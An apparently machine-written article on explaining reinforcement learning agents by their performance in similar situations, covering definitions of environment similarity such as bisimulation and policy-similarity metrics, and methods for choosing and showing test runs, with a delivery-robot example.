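# Explaining a reinforcement learning agent by its performance in similar situations

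## What it means to explain an agent by its performance elsewhere

A generalisation-based explanation describes a trained agent's competence by showing or reporting its performance in situations similar to the one a user cares about. It belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make agents trained by trial and error understandable to people. Most methods in that branch explain the agent's decisions, either by marking the part of the input that mattered or by replacing a neural network with rules that a person can read. A generalisation-based explanation instead gives the user evidence of how the agent performed elsewhere, and the user has to judge how far that evidence applies to the situation they care about.

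### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly receives a description of its environment's current state and chooses an action. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a number called the reward. For example, the state of a robot that delivers parcels inside office buildings might consist of a camera image, the distances to nearby walls and the parcel's destination. Its actions would be the movements of its wheels, and it might earn a reward of 1 for each delivery and lose a little for each collision. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that the reward may arrive only after many actions, and that each state results from the action before it. Explaining such an agent therefore differs from explaining a program that labels images one at a time.

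Researchers usually write this set-up as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $r(s, a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. One run of the policy from a starting state to the end of the task is a rollout, and the return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

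$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the average return over all the rollouts the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. An office building has far too many possible states for a table with one entry per state, so developers use a neural network as the policy. Nobody can tell from the network's weights why the robot acts as it does.

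Agents are trained in one set of environments, often simulated, and deployed in another. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023), a review of 189 studies, attributes the need for explanations partly to this change. Developers can specify a return for the agent to maximise, but they cannot easily specify everything that will matter in use. Bekkemoen's example is robustness to distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent meets in training or testing and those it meets later. A robot trained among plaster walls may meet glass partitions, and a high return in training gives no direct information about how it will drive around them.

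### The four elements

Suppose a facilities manager is considering using the robot in a new building, and the supplier reports that it succeeded in 18 of 20 similar building layouts. That statement has four parts, and each can be wrong even if the others are right.

The target situation is the one in which the user wants to know how the agent will perform. Here it is the manager's building, but that description is imprecise, because the same corridors may be one target at night and another at nine in the morning, when they are full of people.

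The reported environments are the 20 layouts where the supplier ran the robot. It matters how the supplier picked them and whether the robot had trained in any of them. If it had, the 18 successes may be due to its familiarity with those corridors, and be weak evidence of how it would perform in a building it has never entered.

The third element is the measure of performance, in this case the success rate, which is the share of rollouts in which the agent completes the task. The supplier could also have reported the average return, which would count collisions, or shown videos. A success rate is easy to understand but leaves out a lot, since a robot that scrapes three walls while delivering every parcel scores the same as one that delivers them all without a collision. The sample is also small. Even if the supplier had drawn the 20 layouts at random from all buildings of this kind and made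 one attempt in each, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 68% to 99%.

Finally, the supplier invites the manager to infer that the robot will probably work in the new building too. This doesn't follow from the 20 results alone, because it also assumes that the new building resembles the reported ones in whatever the robot's success depends on. That assumption can be false even if every reported number is true. If both failures happened in buildings with glass doors, and the new building has glass doors, the manager should expect a success rate far below 90%. The inference therefore depends heavily on what "similar" means, which could be that the camera images look alike or that the buildings are alike in the things that matter to the task, such as doors and obstacles.

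### What other explanations would tell the manager

The robot reaches a junction in the new building and turns left. Three familiar kinds of explanation address either that turn or turns in general.

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the camera image that marks the regions most important for the choice of action. One common method, which Saulières (2026) describes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, is to blur one small patch of the image at a time and measure how much the policy's output changes. The manager might see a bright patch over a door frame and learn that this part of the image influenced this turn.

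A decision-tree copy is a simpler policy that developers train to imitate the original. Each branching point tests a feature of the state and each leaf specifies an action, so the manager could read off a rule such as "if the corridor ahead is narrower than a metre, turn". The tree describes how the robot decides in general, to the extent that the copy matches the original.

A counterfactual explanation describes a nearby state in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, the robot would have driven straight on if the trolley had been half a metre further to the right.

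Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, sorted explanation methods by the user questions they can answer. They matched saliency maps to "why" questions, tree copies mainly to "how" questions, and counterfactual features to "why not" questions and questions about what would have to change to get a different output. They separately added a category for questions about performance, along with questions about a model's training data and output, as descriptive information about the model.

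The separation is sensible because the manager could have the heat map, the tree and the counterfactual and still not know how often parcels will arrive. The record of 18 out of 20 helps predict how well the robot will do here, but it doesn't explain why the robot turned left. The two kinds of answer can still help each other. If a faithful saliency map showed that the robot steers by the ceiling lights, the manager would know to compare ceiling lights before trusting a record from other buildings.

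### Where the idea comes from

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, a doctoral thesis at Brown University (Lee, 2022), gives the fullest account of the link between generalisation and explanation. Its argument starts from the idea that people explain things by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Explaining an agent therefore requires answering questions such as what it would do if an enemy in a video game were not in its way. Someone can put the agent in that altered situation and watch, but the outcome helps explain the agent's original choice only if the agent still acts sensibly there. If it has never learned to cope with the altered situation, its behaviour reflects the gap in its training.

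Lee illustrates this with a grid of 25 by 16 cells, in which an agent always moves right, straight or diagonally, around a wall and towards a goal worth a reward of 1. Some cells along the way give an extra 0.1. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. After training, it followed the best route from its starting cell, so testing it only from there would have revealed no problem. Lee then examined two off-policy states, cells that the agent could reach but does not reach when it follows its own policy. Under the optimal policy, one of these cells leads to the goal and the other does not, a difference that could be used to explain the effect of the wall. Under the learned policy, neither leads to the goal, so comparing them would not reveal that effect.

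Lee writes that the work began from a belief that high-performing agents have a general understanding of their environments and would behave appropriately in counterfactual situations. Experiments with colleagues on an Atari game gave evidence against that belief. The thesis turns to a different method, which compares two policies to find the state where switching from one to the other matters most.

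This evidence concerns the assumption that an agent generalises, and does not test whether a user learns anything from a track record. The assumption matters in a slightly different way for a track record than for Lee's comparisons. According to Lee, counterfactuals cannot explain an agent that fails to generalise, but a report of "3 out of 20" would still give the facilities manager a useful warning. A track record misleads when generalisation is uneven, so that the agent copes with the reported environments but fails in the target.

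Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) explain an agent to users by showing them videos of how it acts in unfamiliar situations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, first presented at a 2021 workshop, they steer the agent into states it would not normally visit, then hand control back to its policy. They distinguish this from earlier work by Witty, Lee and others, who also started agents from unusual states, but did so to characterise how the agents generalised, not to explain their behaviour to people.

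### A category that the surveys do not have

"Generalisation-based explanation" is not a standard label. Saulières surveyed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (October 2026). The survey classifies methods by what they explain and how they explain it. They can explain the agent's whole policy (176 works), a particular sequence of its actions (13) or a single action (90). The approaches to explaining policies include readable policies, summaries of behaviour, readable models of the environment and visual analysis. No category at any level covers performance in similar environments.

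Saulières places the methods closest to this one in different branches of the classification. The work of Frost and colleagues is under policy summaries, with twelve other works that show users sequences of behaviour. Four more works are under the explanation of single actions, because they justify a choice by the probability of reaching a certain state. In one of them, the agent tracks its chance of reaching the goal from each state during training, and can answer "why this action and not that one?" with a probability of success. This is a kind of performance report, but it covers the environment the agent learned in. Outside the classification, Saulières recommends statistical model checking as a neighbouring field that could help users decide whether to use a policy. It samples runs of a system to estimate how confidently one can say that the system satisfies a stated property.

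Other surveys leave the same gap. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) sort methods into those that explain single actions by features of the state, identify influential training experiences, or describe long-term behaviour. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. Bekkemoen divides the field by whether the agent is interpretable, produces its own explanations or needs to be explained afterwards.

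The idea's absence from four taxonomies is weak evidence that it lacks merit, especially since researchers have not agreed on a taxonomy, as Saulières notes. But it does mean that relevant studies go by other names. Tests on people are also scarce across the field, with user studies in 55 of the 238 works that Saulières places squarely within it.

### Explanation or evaluation

A critic can object that the supplier's success rate of 18 out of 20 is only an evaluation and explains nothing, and respectable definitions of explanation support this objection. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Lee cites, takes an explanation to be information about an event's causal history, and the supplier's figure contains no causal history of any delivery. In the scheme of Dazeley and colleagues, even the lowest level of explanation covers how an agent interpreted its input and how that input affected its output,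 and the next level covers its current goal, but a success rate gives no information about either level.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes a similar distinction between two kinds of trust. A patient may trust a doctor who justifies a claim by citing respectable studies, or a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The paper calls the first kind intrinsic trust, which requires the user to understand the system's reasoning and find it acceptable. The second kind, extrinsic trust, comes "not through explanation, but through behavior", and an agent's record in similar buildings is clearly a basis for this kind.

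Others define explanation more broadly. For Bekkemoen, AI is explainable if people can understand how it works, what its strengths and weaknesses are, and how it will behave in unseen situations. A good performance report is meant to convey the last two. Liao and colleagues note that much of the machine-learning literature restricts explanation to the reasons behind a model's decisions, and they favour a broader usage that includes information about data and performance. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), which applies their list of questions to end users, keeps performance among the needs.

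Definitions cannot show that a report is useful. A better argument on this side is that the report can tie the user's trust to what the system can do. According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, trust is warranted when the system's actual capability causes it, so that a change in the capability would change the trust. Suppose the supplier ships a faulty update and the robot now succeeds in only 9 of the 20 layouts. An accurate report would show the drop, and the manager's confidence would presumably fall too. Trust based on an attractive control panel would not change, because the panel would look the same. Trust that changes with capability is calibrated, and it protects the manager both from relying on a robot that fails and from rejecting one that works. The same paper adds that the cases in the evaluation must match those in which the user will later depend on the system.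 This is the premise of similarity again, and without it the report can make the manager confident about using the robot in a building where the results don't apply.

The critic is right that a bare success rate supports a prediction without identifying a cause. The objection weakens as the report gives more detail about how the environments differ. Lee borrows a distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl between association, which is observing that two things occur together, and intervention, which is changing one thing and seeing what happens. A list of 20 assorted buildings gives the manager associations at best, because the two buildings with failures probably differ from the rest in many ways. The supplier could instead run the robot twice in every layout, once with wooden doors and once with glass ones. If deliveries consistently fail only behind glass doors, the manager has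 learned that glass doors cause failures, but not how they disrupt the network.

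## How "similar" is defined

The supplier's record of 18 successes in 20 layouts is useful to the facilities manager only if those layouts resemble the new building. Researchers have defined resemblance in at least six ways, which differ mainly in how they determine that two situations are alike. They may rely on the programmer of a simulator, the rules of the environment, the agent's own network or a person comparing the two. Few of these definitions come from work on explanation. Researchers devised most of them to test agents, or to reuse in one task what an agent had learned in another, so a definition's success there is not evidence that it helps users judge an agent.

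### By construction

The simplest approach is to generate many environments from one program and treat them as similar because they share a source. The formal version is the contextual Markov decision process, in which each state has two parts. One part changes as the agent acts, and the other, the context, stays fixed throughout a rollout. The context can affect the rewards, the transitions, the agent's observations or its starting point. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of four rooms whose context is the agent's starting cell, the goal's location and the positions of the doorways. For the delivery robot, the context might be the floor plan and the type of door.

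Researchers then choose one set of contexts for training and another for testing. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this set-up and its usual measure, the gap between an agent's performance in training contexts and in test contexts.

Under this definition, the programmer decides what is similar. If the program varies the doorways but never the lighting, it can't produce a building with different lighting, however ordinary that building may be. The definition also doesn't measure how far apart two environments are. The programmer can count the difference in each parameter, but differences of the same size may matter very differently. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) uses a jumping task with 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights, which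 make 286 environments. The agent has to jump at an exact distance from the obstacle, so moving the obstacle by one position changes when it must jump, but raising the floor by ten levels doesn't.

Experimenters can also start from one environment and edit its underlying state. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built an editable version of Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns reward by covering the segments of a track while avoiding five enemies. Their existential changes add or remove an object, such as a piece of track or up to four enemies. Their parameterised changes alter a value, for example by shifting one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path or marking up to four segments as already covered. Each edit changes a single component, as in the comparison of wooden and glass doors. Witty, Lee and colleagues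 recommend choosing the kind and size of edit to match the variation that developers expect in use, so the choice again depends on what developers foresee.

### By what the agent can reach

Witty and colleagues also sort states by whether the agent could have encountered them. They start from the set $S$ of valid states and a small probability $\alpha$. A state is reachable if some policy would bring the agent to it from the usual starting states with probability greater than $\alpha$. This gives three sets:

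- On-policy states, $S_{\text{on}}$, are those that the agent encounters with probability greater than $\alpha$ when it follows its own policy $\pi$.
- Off-policy states, $S_{\text{off}}$, are the remaining reachable states.
- Unreachable states, $S_{\text{unreachable}}$, are the valid states that no policy reaches.

In a grid like Lee's, where every move takes the agent one column to the right, the upper left corner is unreachable. It is still a valid place to put the agent, which could get from there to the goal. Random coloured dots on an Amidar screen, by contrast, aren't a state of the game, so nobody should expect the agent to cope with them.

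A kind of generalisation corresponds to each set. An agent has high repetition performance if, in every on-policy state,

$$|\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta.$$

Here $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the agent follows its policy from state $s$, $\hat v(s)$ is the agent's own estimate of that return, and $v^*(s)$ is the best expected return that any policy could achieve. The thresholds $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small, so the agent must predict its return accurately and come close to the best achievable return. High interpolation performance requires the same in off-policy states, and high extrapolation performance requires the same in unreachable states. In these two cases, the conditions apply to every action the agent could take first, so $q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, replaces $v(s)$.

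Only extrapolation can distinguish an agent that generalizes from one that visited every reachable state in training. An agent that uses tabular Q-learning, as Lee's did, could visit every reachable cell in training and then do well at repetition and interpolation, although it can't apply what it learned to a new cell. Someone who buys an agent without its training history also can't know whether it trained in a given off-policy state. But if it trained only from the usual starting states, the buyer can be sure that it never trained in an unreachable one.

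Weltevrede and colleagues apply the idea to sets of environments. They call a state reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it in the training contexts, and a context unreachable if its starting state is unreachable. A building with a new floor plan would be an unreachable context for the robot, and every state it enters there would be unreachable too. An unreachable context need not be out of distribution, because the training and test contexts in this work come from the same distribution.

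This definition depends on the environment's rules and starting states. The boundary between on-policy and off-policy states also depends on the agent's policy, so two agents playing the same game can have different off-policy states. The three sets don't measure how similar two states are. For example, an Amidar board with one segment covered before play begins is unreachable, but it looks almost exactly like the board the agent trained on.

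### By rewards and dynamics

Bisimulation, an idea from computer science, compares states directly. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are also bisimilar. This definition is too strict for most purposes. If one state leads to a prize with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.31, they are not bisimilar, even though the difference may be smaller than the error in estimating those probabilities.

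Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2004, replaced this all-or-nothing test with a distance, the bisimulation metric. The original compares states within one environment. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend it to a state $x$ in one environment and a state $y$ in another:

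$$d(x,y) = \max_a \Big\{ |R_1(x,a) - R_2(y,a)| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P_1(\cdot \mid x,a),\, P_2(\cdot \mid y,a);\, d\big) \Big\}.$$

The first term is the difference between the immediate rewards for action $a$ in the two environments. The second compares the possible next states. $P_1(\cdot \mid x,a)$ gives the probability of each next state after action $a$ in $x$, and $P_2$ does the same for $y$. $W_1$, the Wasserstein or Kantorovich distance, is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Ferns and colleagues describe it as a transport problem, with a supply at each state in one copy of the world, a demand at each state in the other, and a shipping cost equal to the distance between the two states. When an action has only one possible outcome, $W_1$ is the distance between the two next states. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later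 differences less weight, and the maximum picks the action for which the two states differ most.

The distance $d$ appears on both sides of the equation because the similarity of two states depends on the similarity of the states that follow. The algorithm starts with every distance at zero, then applies the formula to all pairs repeatedly until the distances stop changing. This requires complete knowledge of both environments, and in the original algorithm the amount of computation grows faster than the fourth power of the number of states, which rules the method out for a robot with a camera. Where the calculation is feasible, the distance limits how much the best achievable returns from two states can differ.

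A user who wants to compare whole buildings also needs a way to combine the distances between states. Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, caution against simply averaging the distances over all pairs of states. A common alternative is the Hausdorff distance, which matches each state to its nearest counterpart in the other environment and takes the largest of these distances. They also review a measure that averages the probability that each recorded step from the target task would have occurred in the source task. These measures can rank known environments by closeness to a new one, but Visús et al. found no theoretical guarantee that the closest is close enough for knowledge to transfer.

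A simpler definition compares rewards and transitions without looking further ahead. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, consider environments with the same states and actions, in which the rewards for any action differ by at most $\xi_r$ and the transition probabilities by at most $\xi_{tr}$. Such environments satisfy Weak Proximity if one policy also earns nearly the best return from the starting state of every environment, and Strong Proximity if that policy is nearly optimal from every state. Malik et al. prove that Weak Proximity is not enough, in the worst case, for an algorithm to learn efficiently across the environments. Environments can therefore have similar rewards and transitions without sharing the structure a learner needs, and they conclude that this closeness is the wrong measure for the purpose. The result is about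 how much training is needed, so it doesn't settle how well a trained agent's performance in one environment predicts its performance in a similar one.

### By optimal behaviour

Agarwal and colleagues object that rewards can be a poor guide to behaviour. Two environments may require the same actions but pay differently, or pay the same for different actions. Their policy similarity metric therefore leaves rewards out and compares what the best policy does in each place:

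$$d^*(x,y) = \text{DIST}\big(\pi^*_1(x), \pi^*_2(y)\big) + \gamma\, W_1\big(P^{\pi^*}_1(\cdot \mid x),\, P^{\pi^*}_2(\cdot \mid y);\, d^*\big).$$

The policies $\pi^*_1$ and $\pi^*_2$ are optimal in the first and second environment. DIST measures how differently they act at the current step. If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, DIST is 0 when both policies choose the same action and 1 when they are certain to choose different ones. The second term again compares the next states by transport cost, but only for the actions that the optimal policies take, so actions they would never choose have no effect.

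In the jumping task, the metric assigns a distance of zero to two states before the jump if the agent is equally far from the obstacle in both, whatever the floor height. It therefore captures a form of semantic similarity based on what matters to the task. But computing it requires the optimal policy in both environments. Agarwal and colleagues could compute it because they used it among training environments, to shape the network's internal representation, and substituted learned policies where they had no optimal ones. A user asking about a new building has neither an optimal nor a learned policy for it.

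### An example in which the definitions disagree

Suppose a jumping task has only three decisions, and at each one the agent either moves right or jumps. It must jump at one decision, which depends on the obstacle's position, and move right at the other two. A mistake ends the run with no reward, and a completed run earns a prize at the last decision. In the target situation, the agent must jump at the second decision and the prize is 1. The supplier has results from two other environments. In A, the obstacle is one place further on, so the agent must jump at the third decision, and the prize is still 1. In B, the obstacle is in the same place as in the target situation, but the prize is 3. Let $\gamma = 0.9$.

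Working backwards from the last decision gives the bisimulation distance between the starting states. The prizes in the target and B differ by 2 at the last decision. One decision earlier there are no rewards to compare, so the distance is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, and at the start it is $0.9 \times 1.8 = 1.62$. A differs from the target at the second decision, where jumping ends the run in A but lets it continue in the target, with a prize of 1 still to come. Those outcomes are a distance of 1 apart, so the distance is 0.9 at the second decision and 0.81 at the start.

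The policy similarity metric gives the opposite ranking. The best actions in B are the same as those in the target, so the distance is 0. In A, the best actions differ from the target's at the second and third decisions, so the distance is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 1 = 1.71$.

| Environment | Correct actions | Prize | Bisimulation distance from target | Policy similarity distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
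| A | right, right, jump | 1 | 0.81 | 1.71 |
| B | right, jump, right | 3 | 1.62 | 0 |

The environment the supplier should report depends partly on what the user wants to know. A perfect agent's return is 0.81 in both the target and A but 2.43 in B, so its average return in B would be three times its return in the target. B is probably the better guide to the success rate. For example, an agent that has only memorised a jump at the second decision succeeds in both B and the target but fails in A.

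A variant of bisimulation that needs less computation follows a single policy in each environment instead of checking every action. With optimal policies, it would put A at a distance of 0 from the target, because a perfect agent receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1 in both. Agarwal and colleagues saw the same effect in the full jumping task, where this variant matched states that were equally far from the start, even though those states call for different actions when the obstacle is in a different place.

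Neither ranking depends on the agent the user is asking about. If the larger prize in B appeared on screen as a bright coin, and the agent had learned to jump at bright objects, it might fail in B and succeed in the target, but neither distance would change.

### By the agent's internal representation

A neural network turns each observation into a list of numbers, layer by layer, before it outputs an action. Two situations can count as similar if these numbers are close. This definition relies on the agent's own network, so it doesn't require the optimal policy or a complete model of the environment. Witty and colleagues recorded the activity of their agent's last layer and measured how far test states were from training states. The distance was larger where the agent performed worse.

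*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) applies this to robots that act on camera images. The method uses generative image editing to simulate changes in the surroundings, such as a different table height or the presence of a person, in ordinary observations. It then computes how far the edited images lie from a set of normal ones in the policy's own representation. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, sets the threshold beyond which an image counts as an anomaly. The supplier of the delivery robot could do something similar with photographs of the new building before the robot made any trips there.

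Closeness inside a network might reflect only similar pixels. *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) examined whether it can also reflect meaning, using Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. The researchers compressed the agent's internal features to two dimensions and sorted them into clusters. In a game about a jumping ninja, states from the same kind of episode fell into one cluster even when the scenes looked different. Fifteen human evaluators watched clips grouped by cluster and mostly agreed with statements that the groups were interpretable. This supports the idea that an agent's representation can follow meaning, but the clustering module was part of training. The researchers note that it made the clusters denser, and the policy also received the cluster label as an input. An agent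 trained in the ordinary way may organise its states less neatly.

### By human judgement or description

People can also decide which situations are alike. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) needed pairs of similar tasks to show to users. They found that human coders who compared the skills each task required were more consistent than text-based distances or language models. Theirs is the only definition here designed to tell people about a robot's performance on similar tasks. Visús and colleagues suggest a more systematic version, in which people list the features that matter. For Pac-Man, these might be the number of ghosts, how the ghosts behave and the type of maze.

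Distances between text descriptions need less labour. A language model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with related meanings lie close together. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, use such embeddings to help predict how a robot will do on tasks that nobody has yet tried. They found that the embeddings gave too much weight to nouns. "Open the drawer" and "close the drawer" share a noun, for example, but require opposite movements. They therefore calculated a separate embedding for the verbs and combined the two:

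$$e = 0.8\, e^{\text{verb}} + 0.2\, e^{\text{task}} + 0.1\, \mathcal N(0,1).$$

The last term is random noise, added to separate descriptions whose embeddings were almost identical. The weight of 0.8 reflects a human judgement about which words matter to a robot arm. It might work poorly for the delivery robot, because almost all its tasks use the verb "deliver" and their difficulty depends on the building.

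Both methods depend on what people notice and write down. A manager who compares two buildings will probably consider the stairs, doors and corridor widths. The manager has no reason to compare the ceiling lights, even if the robot steers by them.

### Why the choice of definition is hard

Most of these definitions ignore the agent, so programmers, bisimulation metrics and human judges can all class two situations as similar when the agent treats them quite differently. In one example from Witty and colleagues, covering a single segment of the Amidar board in advance cut an agent's reward by an order of magnitude, a drop that comparing the two boards would not suggest, since the change left the player with slightly less to do.

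The policy similarity metric has the same limitation, despite its name. A distance of zero means that a perfect agent would act the same way in both situations, but it doesn't show what a flawed agent would do in either. Agarwal and colleagues define a more general version that accepts any policy, including the agent's own. But that calculation would require the agent's actions in the target and the states that follow, which would already show whether the agent succeeds. Visús and colleagues describe a similar problem with metrics that compare an agent's performance in two tasks. These metrics may be the best measures of similarity, but most of them are available only after someone has run the agent in the target task. A generalisation-based explanation is meant to inform the user before then.

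Representation distance avoids this problem because it needs only observations from the target, but it misses differences that the agent's network does not represent. Witty and colleagues point out that a network could also perform badly by conflating states that are meaningfully different. Agarwal and colleagues provide an example in which an agent had to jump over red obstacles and run into green ones. One training method randomly altered the colours in the images to make the agent more robust. Agents trained this way solved 99.6% of the unseen green tasks but 6.2% of the unseen red ones, which the researchers attribute to the network having learned to ignore colour. They did not use the network to judge similarity, but if it hardly represents colour, red and green obstacles should lie close together in its representation. A supplier relying on that distance could then offer the agent's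 record with green obstacles as evidence of how it would handle red ones.

The measure is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If photographs of the new building are far from everything in the robot's training, the manager has reason to doubt the record of 18 out of 20. If they are close, the building may be familiar, or the robot's network may not detect the glass doors.

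## How the reported situations are chosen and shown

After deciding which situations count as similar, the supplier has to get the robot into them, choose which runs to report, and present those runs as videos, numbers or descriptions. These choices affect what the manager can infer, even though the robot stays the same.

### A detour into unfamiliar states

An agent that has learned a task well often takes nearly the same route every time, so videos of its ordinary runs never show the places where a change in circumstances might take it. Frost and colleagues add a detour:

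1. Run the agent's policy in the training environment and pause at a random state.
2. Let a second policy, the exploration policy, choose the actions for a fixed number of steps and take the agent somewhere it doesn't normally go.
3. Hand control back to the agent's own policy until the run ends.
4. Show the user a video of what the agent does after the handover.

Similarly, a technician could steer the delivery robot into a storeroom by remote control and then switch the remote off.

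Frost and colleagues have the agent get to each state through ordinary actions, so the state must be reachable, at least in the training environment. Having a simulator place the agent directly in a random state would be simpler, but it is often hard to restrict the random states to reachable ones. A simulator that placed robots, doors and trolleys at random might put the robot inside a locked cupboard, and the manager would learn nothing about deliveries from a video of it bumping against the door.

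The exploration policy also needs a destination. Ideally, the handover states would have the same distribution as the starting states in the target situation:

$$p_0^{\text{expl}}(s_0) \approx p_0^{\text{test}}(s_0).$$

If the environment otherwise works as it did in training, the same policy will then produce the same range of rollouts in the videos as in use. But nobody knows the right-hand side in advance, so Frost and colleagues assume a uniform prior, which treats every reachable state as equally likely. A user who knows more can change the prior, for example by limiting the detours to states within a certain distance of those seen in training. If the manager counts successes, the share of successful videos could be far from the success rate in daily use, because a uniform prior gives a storeroom as much weight as the reception desk where most deliveries begin.

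In the experiments, the exploration policy was a hand-written "oracle" for a small four-room grid. It picked a reachable cell at random and moved there. This let the researchers test whether varied states help users without also testing a learned exploration policy. A real robot would need a trained exploration policy, which might never find the states that are hardest to reach.

### Five kinds of shift

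Frost and colleagues describe five ways the target can differ from the training environment, and expect their videos to help with three. The robot examples below are illustrations.

| Shift | What changes | Example for the delivery robot | Should the videos help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent starts in a new but reachable state | It starts from the loading bay instead of reception | Yes |
| B | The agent starts in a state that was unreachable in training | It starts in an annexe that had no connecting door | Probably not |
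| C | The environment changes, but the agent's internal representation hardly does | Someone removes a short stretch of wall | Yes |
| D | Actions have different effects everywhere | Newly polished floors make the wheels slip throughout the building | Probably not |
| E | Actions have different effects in a few states | One patch of floor is slippery | Yes, for what follows the slip |

The method was designed for cases like shift A, where the exploration policy can visit the new starting states in advance. In shift B, the policy can't visit the new starting states beforehand. Shift C has the same problem unless the agent's network barely responds to the missing wall. Such an agent will act as if the wall were still there, and the videos already show that behavior. In shift D, the videos and the target diverge even from identical starting states. In shift E, the videos can't be used to predict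 the slip, but they can show what the robot does after the slip leaves it facing an unfamiliar corridor.

The user study tested only shift A, and the videos helped people on one of its two tasks. The claims about C and E are therefore untested, though reasoned, expectations. The claim about C also depends on how the agent's network represents the change, which the manager can't see by inspecting the building. The manager's own case, a building with a new floor plan, is closer to B. Detours through the old building would be useful only as far as the robot's network represents the two buildings similarly.

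### Other ways to produce a situation

Witty and colleagues used three techniques to put their Amidar agents in off-policy states. All three interrupt a game after a multiple of 100 steps, from 100 to 900.

The easiest technique is to let the agent play normally and then force it to take 10 or 20 random actions. This works in large environments, but the random actions may end the game before the test begins, or leave the agent in a state it would have visited anyway. Another technique takes states from human players. Four people played 30 games each, and the researchers extracted states from 75 of the longer recordings. People may play out of curiosity instead of to maximize the score, so they can reach states that no reward-seeking agent would choose. The last technique, agent swaps, puts the agent into the middle of a game played by another trained agent. It needs no human labour, but it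 produces unfamiliar states only if the two agents play differently.

Editing the simulator directly produces unreachable states. Besides changing enemies and covered segments, Witty and colleagues added a vertical piece of track at a random place and started the player on a random free tile at least one tile away from any enemy. They prefer such edits for diagnosis because a state taken from a human game differs from the agent's usual states in many ways at once.

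An altered situation may also be harder for any agent, so the researchers trained separate benchmark agents in the altered conditions to see how much reward was available there. A supplier who reports that the robot delivers few parcels in crowded corridors could use the same check to find out whether a robot trained in those corridors would deliver more.

### Searching for varied runs

Choosing situations at random tends to produce many similar videos. *REACT* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an evolutionary search to choose the agent's starting positions, each written as a string of bits. The algorithm runs the agent from ten random positions and scores the runs. It then creates new positions by combining the strings of high-scoring ones and flipping single bits, runs the agent from those, and keeps the ten best of the old and new positions. It repeats this for 40 rounds,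 then shows the user the ten remaining runs.

The score of a run $\tau$ depends on the other runs in the set $\mathcal T$:

$$\mathcal F(\tau,\mathcal T) = D_g(\tau,\mathcal T) + \min_{t \in \mathcal T}\left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} D_l(\tau)\\ C(\tau)\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} D_l(t)\\ C(t)\end{pmatrix}\right\rVert .$$

Global diversity, $D_g$, measures how far the run's path lies from the most similar other path. Local diversity, $D_l$, is the share of the grid that the run covers, and certainty, $C$, is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took. The second term is large when no other run has a similar combination of coverage and certainty. Altmann and colleagues say they want runs in which the agent is uncertain, but the formula gives a higher score to any unusual level of certainty, high or low. They leave the return out of the score because they are looking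 for varied behaviour, and use the return afterwards to check whether the search found any.

In one test, the agent had learned to cross an empty grid from a single starting cell. Random starting cells mostly produced successful runs, but the search also found cells from which the agent never reached the goal. Another test compared three versions of a simulated robot arm. From the usual starting position, longer training seemed to make the arm slightly better, and random starts showed no revealing difference. In the runs selected by the search, the versions trained longer had more variable returns and a lower median return. This is a reason to examine those versions closely, but it doesn't prove that they are worse in ordinary use, because the search is designed to pick unusual runs.

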